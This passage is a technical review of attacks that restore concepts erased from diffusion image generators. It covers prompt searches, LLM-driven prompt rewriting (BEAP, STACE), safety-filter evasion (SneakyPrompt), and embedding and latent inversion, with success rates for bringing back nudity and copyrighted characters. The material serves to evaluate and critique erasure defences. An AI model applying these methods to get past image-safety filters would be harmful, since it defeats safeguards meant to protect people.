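A black-box attacker, in the strict sense, can only type a prompt, look at the picture and type another prompt, like someone using an image generator through a website. But papers use the term for at least four different tests, which give the attacker very different amounts of help. They also label the same attack differently. For example, MMA-Diffusion is a 2024 attack with a published list of adversarial prompts. *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as a white-box attack, *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) as a black-box attack with access to the target's text encoder, and *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as static testing. Part of the disagreement is about whether to classify how the prompts were found or how they are used.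 Finding them required access to some part of a model, but anyone can now send the finished list to any generator.

| Kind of test | What the attacker sees of the target | What the search optimises | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a fixed list | The final images | Nothing | These prompts don't work on this model |
| Preparing prompts on a surrogate | Nothing until the prompts are ready | Closeness to the concept in the surrogate's text encoder | The erasure held, or the surrogate was a poor match |
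| Searching by queries | An image or a refusal after every prompt | A score the attacker computes from each response | This search found nothing within its number of queries |
| Letting a language model revise prompts | An image after every prompt | Similar scores, which the language model reads before it writes again | This language model found no wording within its number of tries |

### Replaying a fixed list

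Replay needs the fewest resources of any test and is the easiest to repeat across many models. Real attackers also use it. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes a "re-use" attack, in which the attacker takes prompts that he or somebody else found earlier. This saves him the queries needed to find new ones, but the prompts may work less often than they did at first, because the generator starts from different random noise each time.

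A successful replay is strong evidence of a weakness, since repeating it takes no skill. A failed replay is only weak evidence that the concept is gone, because the prompts suited another model and the concept can survive under wordings not on the list. A public list also becomes a weaker test over time, as developers can train against it. A model that resists the MMA-Diffusion prompts may have lost the concept, or it may only have learned to resist those prompts.

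### Preparing prompts on a text encoder

Ring-A-Bell, which Miksa and colleagues included in their comparison, creates new prompts without querying the target model. In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that erasure often breaks the link between a concept and its usual words but leaves other associations in place. Their attacker needs only a text encoder, such as CLIP's public one.

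The method first works out what the concept looks like in the encoder's numbers. It takes pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, for example one about a cliff with a lighthouse and one about a bare cliff, and averages the differences between their codes. With $f$ for the text encoder, and $P_i^{+}$ and $P_i^{-}$ for the sentences with and without the concept, the result is a direction

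$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{+})-f(P_i^{-})\right]$$

Averaging over many pairs removes most of what belongs to cliffs and leaves what belongs to lighthouses. The attacker then takes an ordinary prompt $P$, adds the direction to its code with a strength $\eta$, and looks for a sequence of $K$ real tokens whose code comes as close as possible to the sum:

$$\min_{P'}\;\left\lVert f(P')-\left(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\right)\right\rVert^2$$

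Because tokens are discrete, Hsu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate prompts and repeatedly recombines and mutates them. Neither formula includes the erased model, so the same prompts can be used against every target. They also derive a white-box version, of which P4D is a special case, but choose not to use it because it requires both models and the two must have similar architectures.

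According to Hsu and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell raises the rate of inappropriate images by more than 30% for most of the erasure methods they tested. For nudity, they used 95 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of inappropriate requests. The 95 prompts behind Miksa and colleagues' table probably come from this set. Hsu and colleagues also entered prompts made for their tests of erased models into four online services, including Midjourney and DALL·E 2. This replay test covers the whole service, including its filters, so it doesn't show how well any one safeguard works.

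Later measurements of Ring-A-Bell vary a lot. For nudity erased with ESD, Miksa and colleagues measured 36%, Komaei Koma and colleagues 55%, and Xue and colleagues 84%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the studies differed in their prompts, strength of erasure and way of counting attempts, but no single one of them represents the black-box risk of ESD. Against MACE, Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 2% for Ring-A-Bell and 12% for the unmodified prompts, so an attacker who got that result would go back to the unmodified prompts.

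### Searching by queries

An attacker who can see the target's responses can use them to improve the next prompt. SneakyPrompt, an early automated attack of this kind, targets the safety filter around a generator rather than an erased model. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker pays for queries to the online model but has unlimited use of a "shadow" text encoder on his own machine. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, replaces tokens in a prompt. It receives a higher reward when the service returns an image and when that image matches the meaning of the original request.

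An erased model gives the attacker less feedback than a filter does. A filter's refusal is visible, for example as a black picture. A model that no longer draws lighthouses returns some other picture instead, so the attacker needs a separate judge to tell whether the attack is getting closer. A low success rate for SneakyPrompt on an erased model could therefore mean only that the attack lacked the feedback it relies on.

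Dang and colleagues designed DiffZOO for the strict case, in which the attacker submits a prompt, gets an image, and knows nothing about the text encoder. A language model first proposes synonyms for each word of a starting prompt. DiffZOO then keeps two sets of adjustable numbers: for each word, the probability $z_i$ of replacing it, and for each synonym, a weight that determines how often the method picks it. It draws prompts according to these numbers, sends them to the target, and passes the images to a classifier, which yields a loss $J$ that falls as the concept appears. Since the attacker can't compute a gradient through the target, the method estimates one by moving a number by a tiny step $h_k$ in both directions and comparing the losses:

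$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{2h_k}\Big[J(z_i+h_k)-J(z_i-h_k)\Big]$$

This is zeroth-order optimisation, which works well when a small change in the input produces a small change in the loss. That is doubtful here. Dang and colleagues use changes of around 0.00001, and moving a replacement probability from 0.30000 to 0.30001 almost never changes which words the method draws. The estimate is therefore zero when the two prompts are identical, and when they differ by chance, dividing by a tiny number magnifies the resulting difference in loss. The algorithm also tries a batch of randomly drawn prompts before it computes any gradient and stops if one succeeds, so part of its success may come from random synonyms.

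DiffZOO's successes still count. On tests that included 100 nudity prompts from I2P, its average ASR was 8.5% higher than that of earlier attacks. But when DiffZOO fails, the model has only withstood a search among word-for-word replacements, which may have been rather unguided. The search can't drop half the sentence and describe the scene in another way.

### A language model that rewrites the prompt

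BEAP, the attack in *Erased but Exploitable*, removes this restriction by letting a language model write each prompt from scratch. Komaei Koma and colleagues give the language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the name of the erased concept and an initial prompt, and it writes ten paraphrases. The erased model makes an image from each, and three programs score the images:

- A detector reports whether the concept is present (NudeNet for nudity, DINOv2 for objects).
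- ImageReward, a model of human preferences, measures how well the image matches the initial prompt.
- An aesthetic predictor estimates the visual quality of the image.

BEAP picks three of the ten prompts at random, favouring those with high ImageReward scores $R_i$. The probability of picking prompt $i$ is proportional to $\exp(R_i/T)$. A higher temperature $T$ gives weak prompts a better chance and keeps the search from settling too early. The language model then writes ten new prompts based on the chosen ones and all three of their scores. The search stops when an image passes a threshold on every score, or after ten rounds and 100 images.

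BEAP can also give the language model a list of 20 words related to the concept. To choose them, it computes a concept direction in a text encoder, much as Ring-A-Bell does, and takes the nearest words from a vocabulary of common English. The finished prompts contain between one and two of these words on average.

The experiments use the 200 I2P prompts with the most nudity and five erasure methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its safety filters off. SPM, the one method not yet mentioned here, attaches small adapters to the denoising network. These are the results in the version of the paper from May 2026, with one attempt per initial prompt:

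| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | BEAP without word list | BEAP | BEAP, all three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 95% | 99% | 28% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% | 99% | 95% | 69% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% | 86% | 97% | 42% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% | 96% | 99% | 72% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 97% | 99% | 55% |
| Average | 27.2% | 42.0% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 53.2% |

In the first four columns of figures, an image counts as a success when NudeNet finds nudity in it. By that measure, the base model reaches 50% on the unmodified prompts and ESD and SPM reach 46%. These two methods had hardly erased anything before the attack began, so their high ASRs under BEAP are unsurprising. The results for UCE and MACE are stronger evidence that BEAP works, because both methods had suppressed nudity on most of the unmodified prompts and BEAP brought it back on nearly all of them.

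In the last column, the image must also match the initial prompt and look good, and the average falls to 53.2%. Ring-A-Bell scores zero on every method under this rule. Which column to use depends on the attacker's goal. A company worried about any picture of the erased concept should look at the detector alone, while one worried about usable pictures has some reason to prefer the stricter rule. But the base model passes all three thresholds on only 17% of the plain prompts, so the rule also rejects many ordinary images.

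A test with golf balls, a more everyday subject, gives the same impression. Komaei Koma and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 50 plain prompts that name the object. UCE had mostly failed to erase it, since 88% of these prompts still produced a golf ball. With Receler, none did, and Ring-A-Bell raised the rate only to 8%. BEAP raised it to 92%, or 86% without the word list. A tester who had tried only the plain prompts and Ring-A-Bell would have called Receler's erasure of golf balls close to complete.

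The version of 5 October 2026 summarises the nudity results differently. It gives BEAP an average ASR of 97.8%, weighting each erasure method equally and using a held-out judge, one that took no part in the search. The white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk reaches 56.2%. BEAP needs 32.1 image queries per prompt, with each failed prompt counted as the full budget of 100 queries.

The May abstract instead claimed an improvement of more than 60% over prior methods and an average of fifteen prompts per successful attack. Neither claim follows from the averages in the May table. BEAP's average lead over Ring-A-Bell is 55.8 points, and its successful searches took about three rounds of ten prompts, or about 31 prompts. If each failure counts as 100 queries, the same table gives exactly 32.1 queries per prompt, and its average ASR is also 97.8%. The October figures therefore seem to come from the same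 runs, counted more carefully and compared with a different attack.

If so, the description of the judge needs checking. In the May version, NudeNet both supplied one of the scores and decided which attempts succeeded. A search that receives a detector's score can come to favour images that the detector misjudges, so an attack success rate measured with that detector may be somewhat too high.

The results with other settings are also a reason to treat the exact numbers with some caution. With no word list, BEAP reached 63% on UCE with five candidates per round, 95% with ten and only 77% with fifteen, even though fifteen means more images in total. On ESD it reached 99% with no word list, 72% with ten words and 95% with 20. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute such drops to word lists that are too narrow or too noisy, but that shouldn't make a ten-word list do worse than none. Chance probably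 plays a part, so a difference of a few points between two erasure methods isn't reliable, though the conclusion that BEAP beats Ring-A-Bell is safe.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also measured how natural the prompts look. *Perplexity* is how improbable a standard language model finds a text, so ordinary prose scores low. The original I2P prompts average 505, BEAP's 569 and Ring-A-Bell's 4,736. A gibberish detector flagged 26% of BEAP's prompts and all of Ring-A-Bell's, but also 51% of the original I2P prompts, so an operator who used it as a filter would reject about half of the unmodified requests. The experiments ran without the safety filters, so they don't measure how often a deployed service would accept BEAP's or Ring-A-Bell's prompts.

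### A black-box search that beats a white-box one

Anyone who holds the weights can also run BEAP, so the white-box risk on these five models is at least 97.8%, given the same judge and enough queries. If a developer had run only UnlearnDiffAtk and published 56.2% as the worst case, an outsider who could only send prompts could have exceeded that figure by more than 40 points.

UnlearnDiffAtk only adds a few tokens to the original prompt, whereas BEAP can replace the wording entirely. A new description of the scene may therefore restore a concept that no such prefix can. The language model has no gradient to guide it, but it can describe a thing in many ways without naming it. Komaei Koma and colleagues show examples in which a light paraphrase was enough to restore concepts erased with UCE and Receler.

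The gap of 41.6 points doesn't measure how much better one idea is than the other, because the October version states neither the settings nor the budget of UnlearnDiffAtk, and BEAP needs only one success in up to 100 images. But 56.2% doesn't look like the result of a faulty run, since the same attack reached between 42% and 71% on ESD, UCE and MACE in the table of Miksa and colleagues, though with different prompts.

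A tester with the weights should therefore run the black-box attacks as well. They require no additional access, and prompts that BEAP finds could serve as starting points for a gradient search.

### Agents that design their own tests

BEAP's language model revises prompts inside a loop that people designed. In July 2026, Xue and colleagues gave language models control over more of the test with a system called STACE. It receives the erased model's files and a description of the task, then runs ten rounds. In each round, one agent uses a library of research paper summaries to propose a way to make the model reveal the concept. A second agent criticises the proposal as unoriginal, impractical or vague, and the first revises it. A third writes and repairs the code, which produces ten images. A vision-language model judges whether the images show the concept, with NudeNet used for nudity, and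 a summary of the result goes into the next round.

STACE is adaptive in the sense that it learns from earlier rounds against the same target, but it isn't black-box. Its agents have the model's files and can run code on them, so their attacks don't have to be prompts. People who can only type prompts into a website don't have that access, so STACE's success rate doesn't measure the risk from them.

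Xue and colleagues compared it with five other approaches on ten concepts that ESD had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 200 training epochs. Three of the five appear below. One is a plain request to GPT-5 for adversarial prompts, and another is JailFuzzer, whose language-model agents revise prompts after feedback but write no code. Every figure is the share of 100 images that showed the concept:

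| Erased concept | GPT-5 prompts | Ring-A-Bell | JailFuzzer | STACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 56% | 76% | 95% | 80% |
| Bird | 8% | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Dog | 52% | 90% | 42% | 60% |
| Andy Warhol's style | 1% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Picasso's style | 0% | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 56% | 40% | 90% |
| Mickey Mouse | 0% | 1% | 3% | 20% |
| Superman | 0% | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| Nudity | 7% | 84% | 52% | 67% |
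| Violence | 2% | 54% | 69% | 20% |

STACE has the highest average, 51.1%. The paper lists Ring-A-Bell second at 45.9%, but Ring-A-Bell's ten entries average 48.9%, which reduces STACE's lead to about two points. STACE does clearly better on art styles and the two cartoon characters, but clearly worse on dogs, nudity and violence. A developer who wants to estimate the worst case should use the best attack for each concept, which gives an average of 62.2%, eleven points above STACE alone.

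Feedback seems to help attackers. In the table, GPT-5 wrote its prompts without seeing any results and succeeded in 12.6% of images, while JailFuzzer, which uses feedback, succeeded in 42.3%. The two differ in other ways too, but the gap is wide enough that developers shouldn't count asking a language model for a list of tricky prompts as a test against adaptive attackers.

In its other experiments, the paper uses a more generous measure, counting a proposal as a success if at least one of its ten images shows the concept. Against ESD, 68% of proposals succeeded after 200 epochs and 39% after 500. Among the other erasure methods, the success rate ranged from 34% for MACE to 68% for SPM. Stronger erasure seems to help, but some of these differences come from code that failed to run. With ESD, 92% of proposals ran after 200 epochs but only 71% after 500. Among those that ran, the success rate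 fell from about 74% to 55%, a smaller drop than among all proposals. For MACE, 73% ran, and a little under half of those succeeded.

All ten proposals failed in three of the 80 combinations of model and concept: Superman erased with MACE, and both Superman and Mickey Mouse erased with UCE. With only ten proposals per run, a second run could come out differently. For Picasso's style, four of ten proposals succeeded in the main experiment, but only one of ten did in a separate experiment that apparently used the same default settings.

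### When the attacker's copy shares parts with the target

Surrogate-based attacks usually depend on the target more than they appear to. Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder, but Komaei Koma and colleagues tested it with the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only against erased versions of that model. ESD, UCE and MACE change the denoising network and leave the text encoder as it was, so the attacker had an exact copy of the target's encoder. Dang and colleagues object to calling this black-box. They add that when the target uses a text encoder from outside the CLIP family, the same procedure becomes a transfer attack, which succeeds only if prompts found with one model also work on another.

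A low result may then reflect the mismatch between the public text encoder and the model's own. That would explain why Ring-A-Bell never succeeded against AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, in Miksa and colleagues' table. Prompts whose codes lie near the concept in the public encoder can have quite different codes in the retrained one, so the attacker was probably relying on the wrong encoder to choose prompts. An attacker who can query the model might do better, because he can see what his prompts produce.

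An attacker targeting a closed commercial model may not know which encoder it uses, or may know but be unable to get it. Yang and colleagues had an exact shadow copy of Stable Diffusion's encoder because it is a public CLIP encoder. DALL·E 2's CLIP encoder was not public, so they used a related open encoder and assumed that prompts would transfer between the two.

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. BEAP normally draws its word list from the target's encoder. They used the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead, kept the targets the same, and measured BEAP again on four of the erasure methods. The average ASR was 98.0%, against 97.5% with the matching encoder and 94.3% without any word list. BEAP therefore appears not to need the target's encoder. But BEAP gains little from an encoder anyway, so this result can't be extended to Ring-A-Bell, which depends on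 one entirely. Both encoders also belong to the CLIP family, and the targets were still versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Query attacks avoid the surrogate problem in principle, since the target itself supplies the feedback, but their published success rates still come mostly from one old, public generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xue and colleagues offer one of the few measurements on another. When they used ESD to erase concepts from SDXL, a larger model in the same family, 32.5% of proposals succeeded, less than half the share on version 1.4. They take this to mean that the erasure was more thorough. It could equally mean that methods developed on version 1.4, which fill the literature the agents read, work less well on other models. A stronger attack on the erased SDXL might settle this, but a test on the unerased SDXL would not, because any sensible prompt already succeeds there.

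The same doubt applies to black-box attacks that add an image to the prompt, such as REFORGE. For any attack prepared on a surrogate, a tester can measure the effect by preparing it once with the target's own encoder and once with an unrelated one, then running both versions against the same erased model. The difference in success rate is how much an outsider would lose if he had to guess which encoder the company uses.

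## Attacks through learned embeddings and starting latents

Most erasure methods, including UCE and ESD, change how the model responds to prompts that name the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* calls this guidance-based avoidance and contrasts it with destruction-based removal, which makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input. A model that only avoids the concept may still generate it when an attacker uses an input that conveys the concept without naming it.

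Classifier-free guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction in every picture, so an unlearning method that damaged this prediction would damage all the model's other pictures too. Some developers therefore protect it deliberately. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) retrain only the cross-attention matrices for keys and values, and add a loss term that keeps the prediction for an empty prompt and a latent of pure noise close to the base model's. This helps to preserve other pictures, but it also gives an attacker who leaves the prompt empty something close to the base model to start from. Their robustness test wouldn't reveal this, because the two attacks they list for it, UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion, both work through the text input.

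An empty prompt also switches guidance off, because the sampler's two predictions become identical and their difference is zero. Only $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$ remains, so anything specific about the picture has to come from the starting latent.

### One benchmark with three kinds of input

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler through prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. The erased concepts were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of subjects such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and the base model was Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each class, the base model made 150 pictures from five simple prompts with 30 seeds each. The embedding attack learned one embedding from each picture in 1,500 steps, and the latent attack ran DDIM inversion on each one.

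Both attacks come in a white-box version, which uses the erased model itself, and a black-box version, which uses a surrogate with the same architecture, apparently the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4. Together with prompts, that makes five scenarios. Weng and colleagues also added adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and a variant of the surrogate embeddings. An object detector, GroundingDINO, served as the judge, and each image counted as one attempt:

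| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the surrogate | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, learned from slightly noisy pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Latent from the surrogate, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
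| Latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler trains against adversarial embeddings, and it appears to resist text attacks by an attacker who can't read its weights. Adversarial prompts and surrogate embeddings do no better than plain requests, at about 12% to 15%. Embeddings learned on the erased model raise the figure to 56.0%. A surrogate latent with an empty prompt raises it to 79.0%, and a latent computed on the erased model raises it to 94.4%. A tester who tried only text attacks would rank Receler far ahead of ESD, but Receler does worse than ESD against surrogate latents.

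Results also differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. With plain prompts, the Receler model still produced automobiles in 50.7% of images, but dogs in only 2.0%. Embeddings learned on the erased model brought dogs back in 92.0% of images and birds in only 18.0%, so a test on birds alone would have made the embedding attack look weak.

ESD and UCE are not trained to resist attacks, and embeddings learned on the erased model break both almost completely. Surrogate embeddings work much less well, but they improve when the attacker adds a little random noise to the reference pictures before learning from them. For ESD, the noise raises the attack's success rate from 41.2% to 74.0%. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the embedding's meaning drifting. An embedding learned from a clean picture of an airplane may be close to the word "airplane", which the erasure covers,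 while one learned from a noisy picture may be further away.

The two rows for latents show almost no difference for UCE between inverting on the erased model and inverting on the surrogate. The rates are identical in five of the ten classes and differ by one or two images out of 150 in the others. With ESD, latents from the erased model succeed much more often than latents from the surrogate. The way the methods work may explain this. UCE's edit covers only certain words, so with an empty prompt its model is almost the base model, and both attackers are inverting on nearly the same network. ESD's fine-tuning seems to have shifted the empty-prompt predictions too, so a latent from the base model no longer leads to the same picture. Inverting on the ESD model itself accounts for the shift and recovers the picture.

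All three methods score 93% to 95%, which is about as high as this test can go. The judge detected the concept in 96.1% of the reference pictures, so a system that returned its input unchanged would get that score.

Naming the erased concept in the prompt weakens the latent attack on ESD and Receler, presumably because the name triggers the erasure, but not on UCE. With latents from the erased model and the prompt "image", the three methods reproduce the concept in 71% to 77% of outputs. When the prompt names the concept, the rate is 57% for ESD, 60% for Receler and 91% for UCE.

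Weng and colleagues also took latents from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the base model. With these latents, ESD and Receler models reproduced the concept in about 90% of images, more than with the first surrogate, while the rate for UCE fell from 95% to 78%. Weng and colleagues attribute the rise to the mismatch between the two models, which puts the latents outside the region where the erasure was trained to work, but this doesn't explain the fall for UCE.

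In the black-box rows, the attacker can't read the erased weights, but he has to submit a raw embedding or latent, which few websites accept. Image-editing services are a possible exception. Many editing tools invert an uploaded picture into a latent before they change it. If a service runs that inversion on its own erased model, a user who can only upload pictures gets the white-box latent without seeing the weights. He gains little from reconstruction alone, since he must already have the airplane picture he gets back. He gains more if he can also change the picture with a prompt, which makes it a combined attack.

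### A repair that acts while the picture forms

Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE, which leaves the weights alone and intervenes once during sampling, about a fifth of the way through. It adds up the cross-attention maps that show where in the latent the concept's name finds a match, and marks every cell above a threshold. With $M$ for this mask (1 in marked cells, 0 elsewhere) and $\xi$ for fresh random noise, it replaces the latent with

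$$z_t^{*}=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi$$

The sampler then continues as usual and generates new content for the marked region, while the rest of the picture stays much the same. In the main description, the maps come from the standard, unerased model, so the operator has to keep a model that still recognises the concept.

With latents from the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE lowers the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Receler's 42.2% is still nearly three times its rate with plain prompts. The effect also depends on the object. With UCE, the share of images showing trucks falls from 95% to 27%, while the share showing automobiles falls only from 98% to 82%.

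Computing the white-box latents requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has the weights can skip the defence step, as with other interventions at sampling time. The experiments also use the same latents with and without the defence, so they measure only a static attack. An attacker who knew that the sampler would overwrite part of the latent at a fixed step could plan around it, but *M-ErasureBench* does not test such an adaptive attack.

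### Inverting a picture without a prompt

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, built a more exact inversion for the same purpose. The difficulty comes from the DDIM formula. Solved for the noisier latent, it reads

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

$$a_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}-a_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, because the network needs it as input to predict its noise. Ordinary inversion instead uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$, which is already known. The two predictions differ slightly, and the error carries over into the next step. Xiang and colleagues argue that a fitting prompt keeps the predictions steady, and that without one the errors accumulate over the 50 steps. Using the concept's name as the prompt doesn't help, because erasure has changed how the model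 responds to it.

TINA, short for text-free inversion attack, treats each step as a *fixed-point problem*: it looks for a $z_t$ that comes out unchanged when put into the right-hand side. It begins with the ordinary estimate and improves it in 25 optimisation steps that reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z_t)=\lVert a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\rVert_2^2$$

After 50 inversion steps, the attacker gives the resulting starting latent to the same erased model, again with an empty prompt. The unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates the target pictures, 50 for each object or style.

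After ESD was used to erase tench, inversion with the text prompt succeeded for 30% of the pictures, and EasyInv, a general-purpose inversion method, for 24%. TINA succeeded for 70%, or 46% with too few optimisation steps. Weng and colleagues report a success rate above 90% for ordinary inversion with an empty prompt, but their test only checked for an airplane or a cat, while a tench is one particular fish. Xiang and colleagues observe that ordinary inversion keeps the rough layout of a picture but loses fine texture, which matters more for recognising a species or a painter's brushwork.

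TINA's most striking results are on models with adversarial training. Against STEREO, TINA recovered Van Gogh's style in 44% of attempts, compared with 4% for Concept Inversion and none of 50 for UnlearnDiffAtk. The failed attempts kept the picture's composition but lost the brushwork. For tench erased with STEREO, TINA reached 72% and the other two attacks 2% each. Against AdvUnlearn, TINA recovered Van Gogh's style in 70% of attempts, compared with 44% for Concept Inversion and 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

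Xiang and colleagues call a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists" in the model. This seems plausible because the erased model generated the image without help from text.

### Why an exact inversion proves little

If the optimisation succeeds perfectly, the loss is zero at every step and each $z_t$ satisfies the fixed-point equation. That equation is a rearranged form of the sampling step, so sampling from $z_t$ leads exactly to $z_{t-1}$, then to $z_{t-2}$, and so on down to the latent of the original picture. This holds for any picture and for any network for which the equations have a solution, regardless of what the network has learned.

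A network that always outputs zero shows this clearly. The equation becomes $z_t=a_t z_{t-1}$, so inversion scales the latent down a little at each step, and the final "starting latent" is a faint copy of the picture. Sampling scales it back up and returns the picture perfectly. The network contains no information about churches or anything else, so the picture came entirely from the starting latent.

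A starting latent is large enough to encode the picture itself. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture and over twenty times as many as a learned embedding. The input in an audit should add as little information as possible, so latent inversion is one of the worst probes to use.

A few months later, in *TINA+*, the same group (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real network, an untrained denoiser with random weights. Ordinary inversion reproduced Van Gogh's style for 48% of the target pictures, and TINA for 60%. With pictures of Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector recognised her in 86% of the outputs from ordinary inversion and 88% of those from TINA. TINA+ adds two changes to prevent this.

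The first change replaces the opening tenth of the inversion steps with random noise, which TINA+ mixes into the picture's latent, as in training, before inverting from there. When the model then regenerates the picture, it has to remove real noise in the last few steps, which an untrained network can't do. This change alone lowers the untrained network's score on Van Gogh from 60% to 28%.

The second change penalises latents that are too short. If $D$ is the number of values in the latent (16,384), mixing noise into the picture gives an expected squared length of

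$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2=\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\alpha_t)\,D$$

As the noise increases, the latent's length should approach that of pure noise. On the untrained network it moved away from that length, much as it does on the network that outputs zero. TINA+ adds a penalty when the squared length falls more than 10 standard deviations below its expected value. At the last step, one standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2D}\approx 181$, so the penalty begins when the squared length is roughly 11% too low. With both changes, the untrained network scores 0% for Van Gogh and for Taylor Swift.

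The table shows both versions of the attack on Van Gogh's style. AC (Ablating Concepts) is a fine-tuning method that maps a concept to a more general one.

| Model under attack | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 72% | 70% |
| AC | 74% | 72% |
| MACE | 72% | 72% |
| SPM | 80% | 74% |
| RECE | 74% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70% | 68% |
| STEREO | 44% | 46% |
| Untrained network | 60% | 0% |

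TINA recovers the style more often from a network that was never trained on a painting than from STEREO, and only 10 points less often than from ESD. The results of the original attack therefore can't show that these models retained anything. TINA also scores between 70% and 80% on seven very different erasure methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk ranges from 2% to 88% on the same seven. Scores that barely change with the model probably reflect how well the inversion works, not what the model retained. Testing the unerased model would show the highest score to expect, but neither paper includes it in its result tables.

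TINA+ is better because it at least needs a trained network to succeed. But the untrained-network control doesn't support Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that TINA+ separates genuine residual knowledge from artefacts. They designed the length penalty after seeing how the untrained network fails, so the 0% shows that the penalty works on that network. It doesn't show what happens with a network that has learned to denoise pictures in general but was never trained on the concept. Such a network can remove light noise from almost any photograph, and photo editors depend on this when they invert pictures that weren't in their model's training data.

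Two other controls would come closer to an answer. One is a model trained without the concept, like the small model in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* whose training data left out one of the ten digits. If TINA+ recovers the missing digit from it as often as from a model trained on all ten, recovery isn't evidence that a model has learned the digit. The other is a concept that the base model can't draw. Xiang and colleagues found one when they tried to repeat their tench experiment on PixArt, a generator with a different architecture. It couldn't generate tench, so they switched to parachutes. After erasure with ESD, prompts produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered 42 of 50. Running TINA+ with the tench pictures on the unerased PixArt would have shown how often the attack "recovers" something that a prompt could never produce, but neither paper reports that test.

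Xiang and colleagues also found that the starting latents for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks looked alike, but the activity they caused inside the denoiser fell into four clusters, one per concept. They take this as consistent with leftover representations of the concepts. But they fed each concept's latents into a different model, the one from which that concept had been erased, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the models.

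### Are the starting latents plausible?

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* that a well-erased model should have no starting latent that both reproduces a picture of the concept and is likely to occur as random noise. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, inverting each picture with its caption as the prompt, so their test also used text.

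For a latent of $D$ numbers, the negative logarithm of its probability density under standard random noise is

$$-\log p(z_T)=\tfrac12\lVert z_T\rVert^2+\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The only part that varies is the squared length, the quantity that TINA+ watches. A high density alone would be a misleading criterion, since the densest point of all is the zero vector, and the network that always outputs zero would pass easily. Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole distributions. They compute the values for pictures of the erased concept ($E$), for unrelated everyday photographs from the COCO collection ($R$), and for true random noise ($\mathcal{N}$). Their measure is a ratio of two distances:

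$$d(E,R)=\frac{\text{distance from } E \text{ to } \mathcal{N}}{\text{distance from } R \text{ to } \mathcal{N}}$$

The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. A ratio near 1 means the latents for churches are about as plausible as those for unrelated photographs, and a high ratio means the erasure has moved them to an unlikely region. The highest ratio in the study was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, while an invented example of successful erasure in the paper has a ratio of 43. Many erased models were close to the unerased model, some ratios were below 1, and all nine methods allowed good reconstructions.

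This control with unrelated images rules out the objection that the erased concept needs a stranger latent than an ordinary photograph does. But the result fits two explanations equally well. The model may have kept its knowledge of churches, or inversion may work on nearly any picture, including churches. Telling them apart would require the ratio for a concept that the model never learned.

A latent's length is also a crude test of its plausibility. A latent with a picture hidden in it, scaled to the right length, would have the same probability density as pure noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory as the ability to generate an image, whether that ability comes from training or from generalisation. Under that definition, their claim that erased models still have memories of the concept holds, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a good enough model could have "memories" of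 images it was never trained on.

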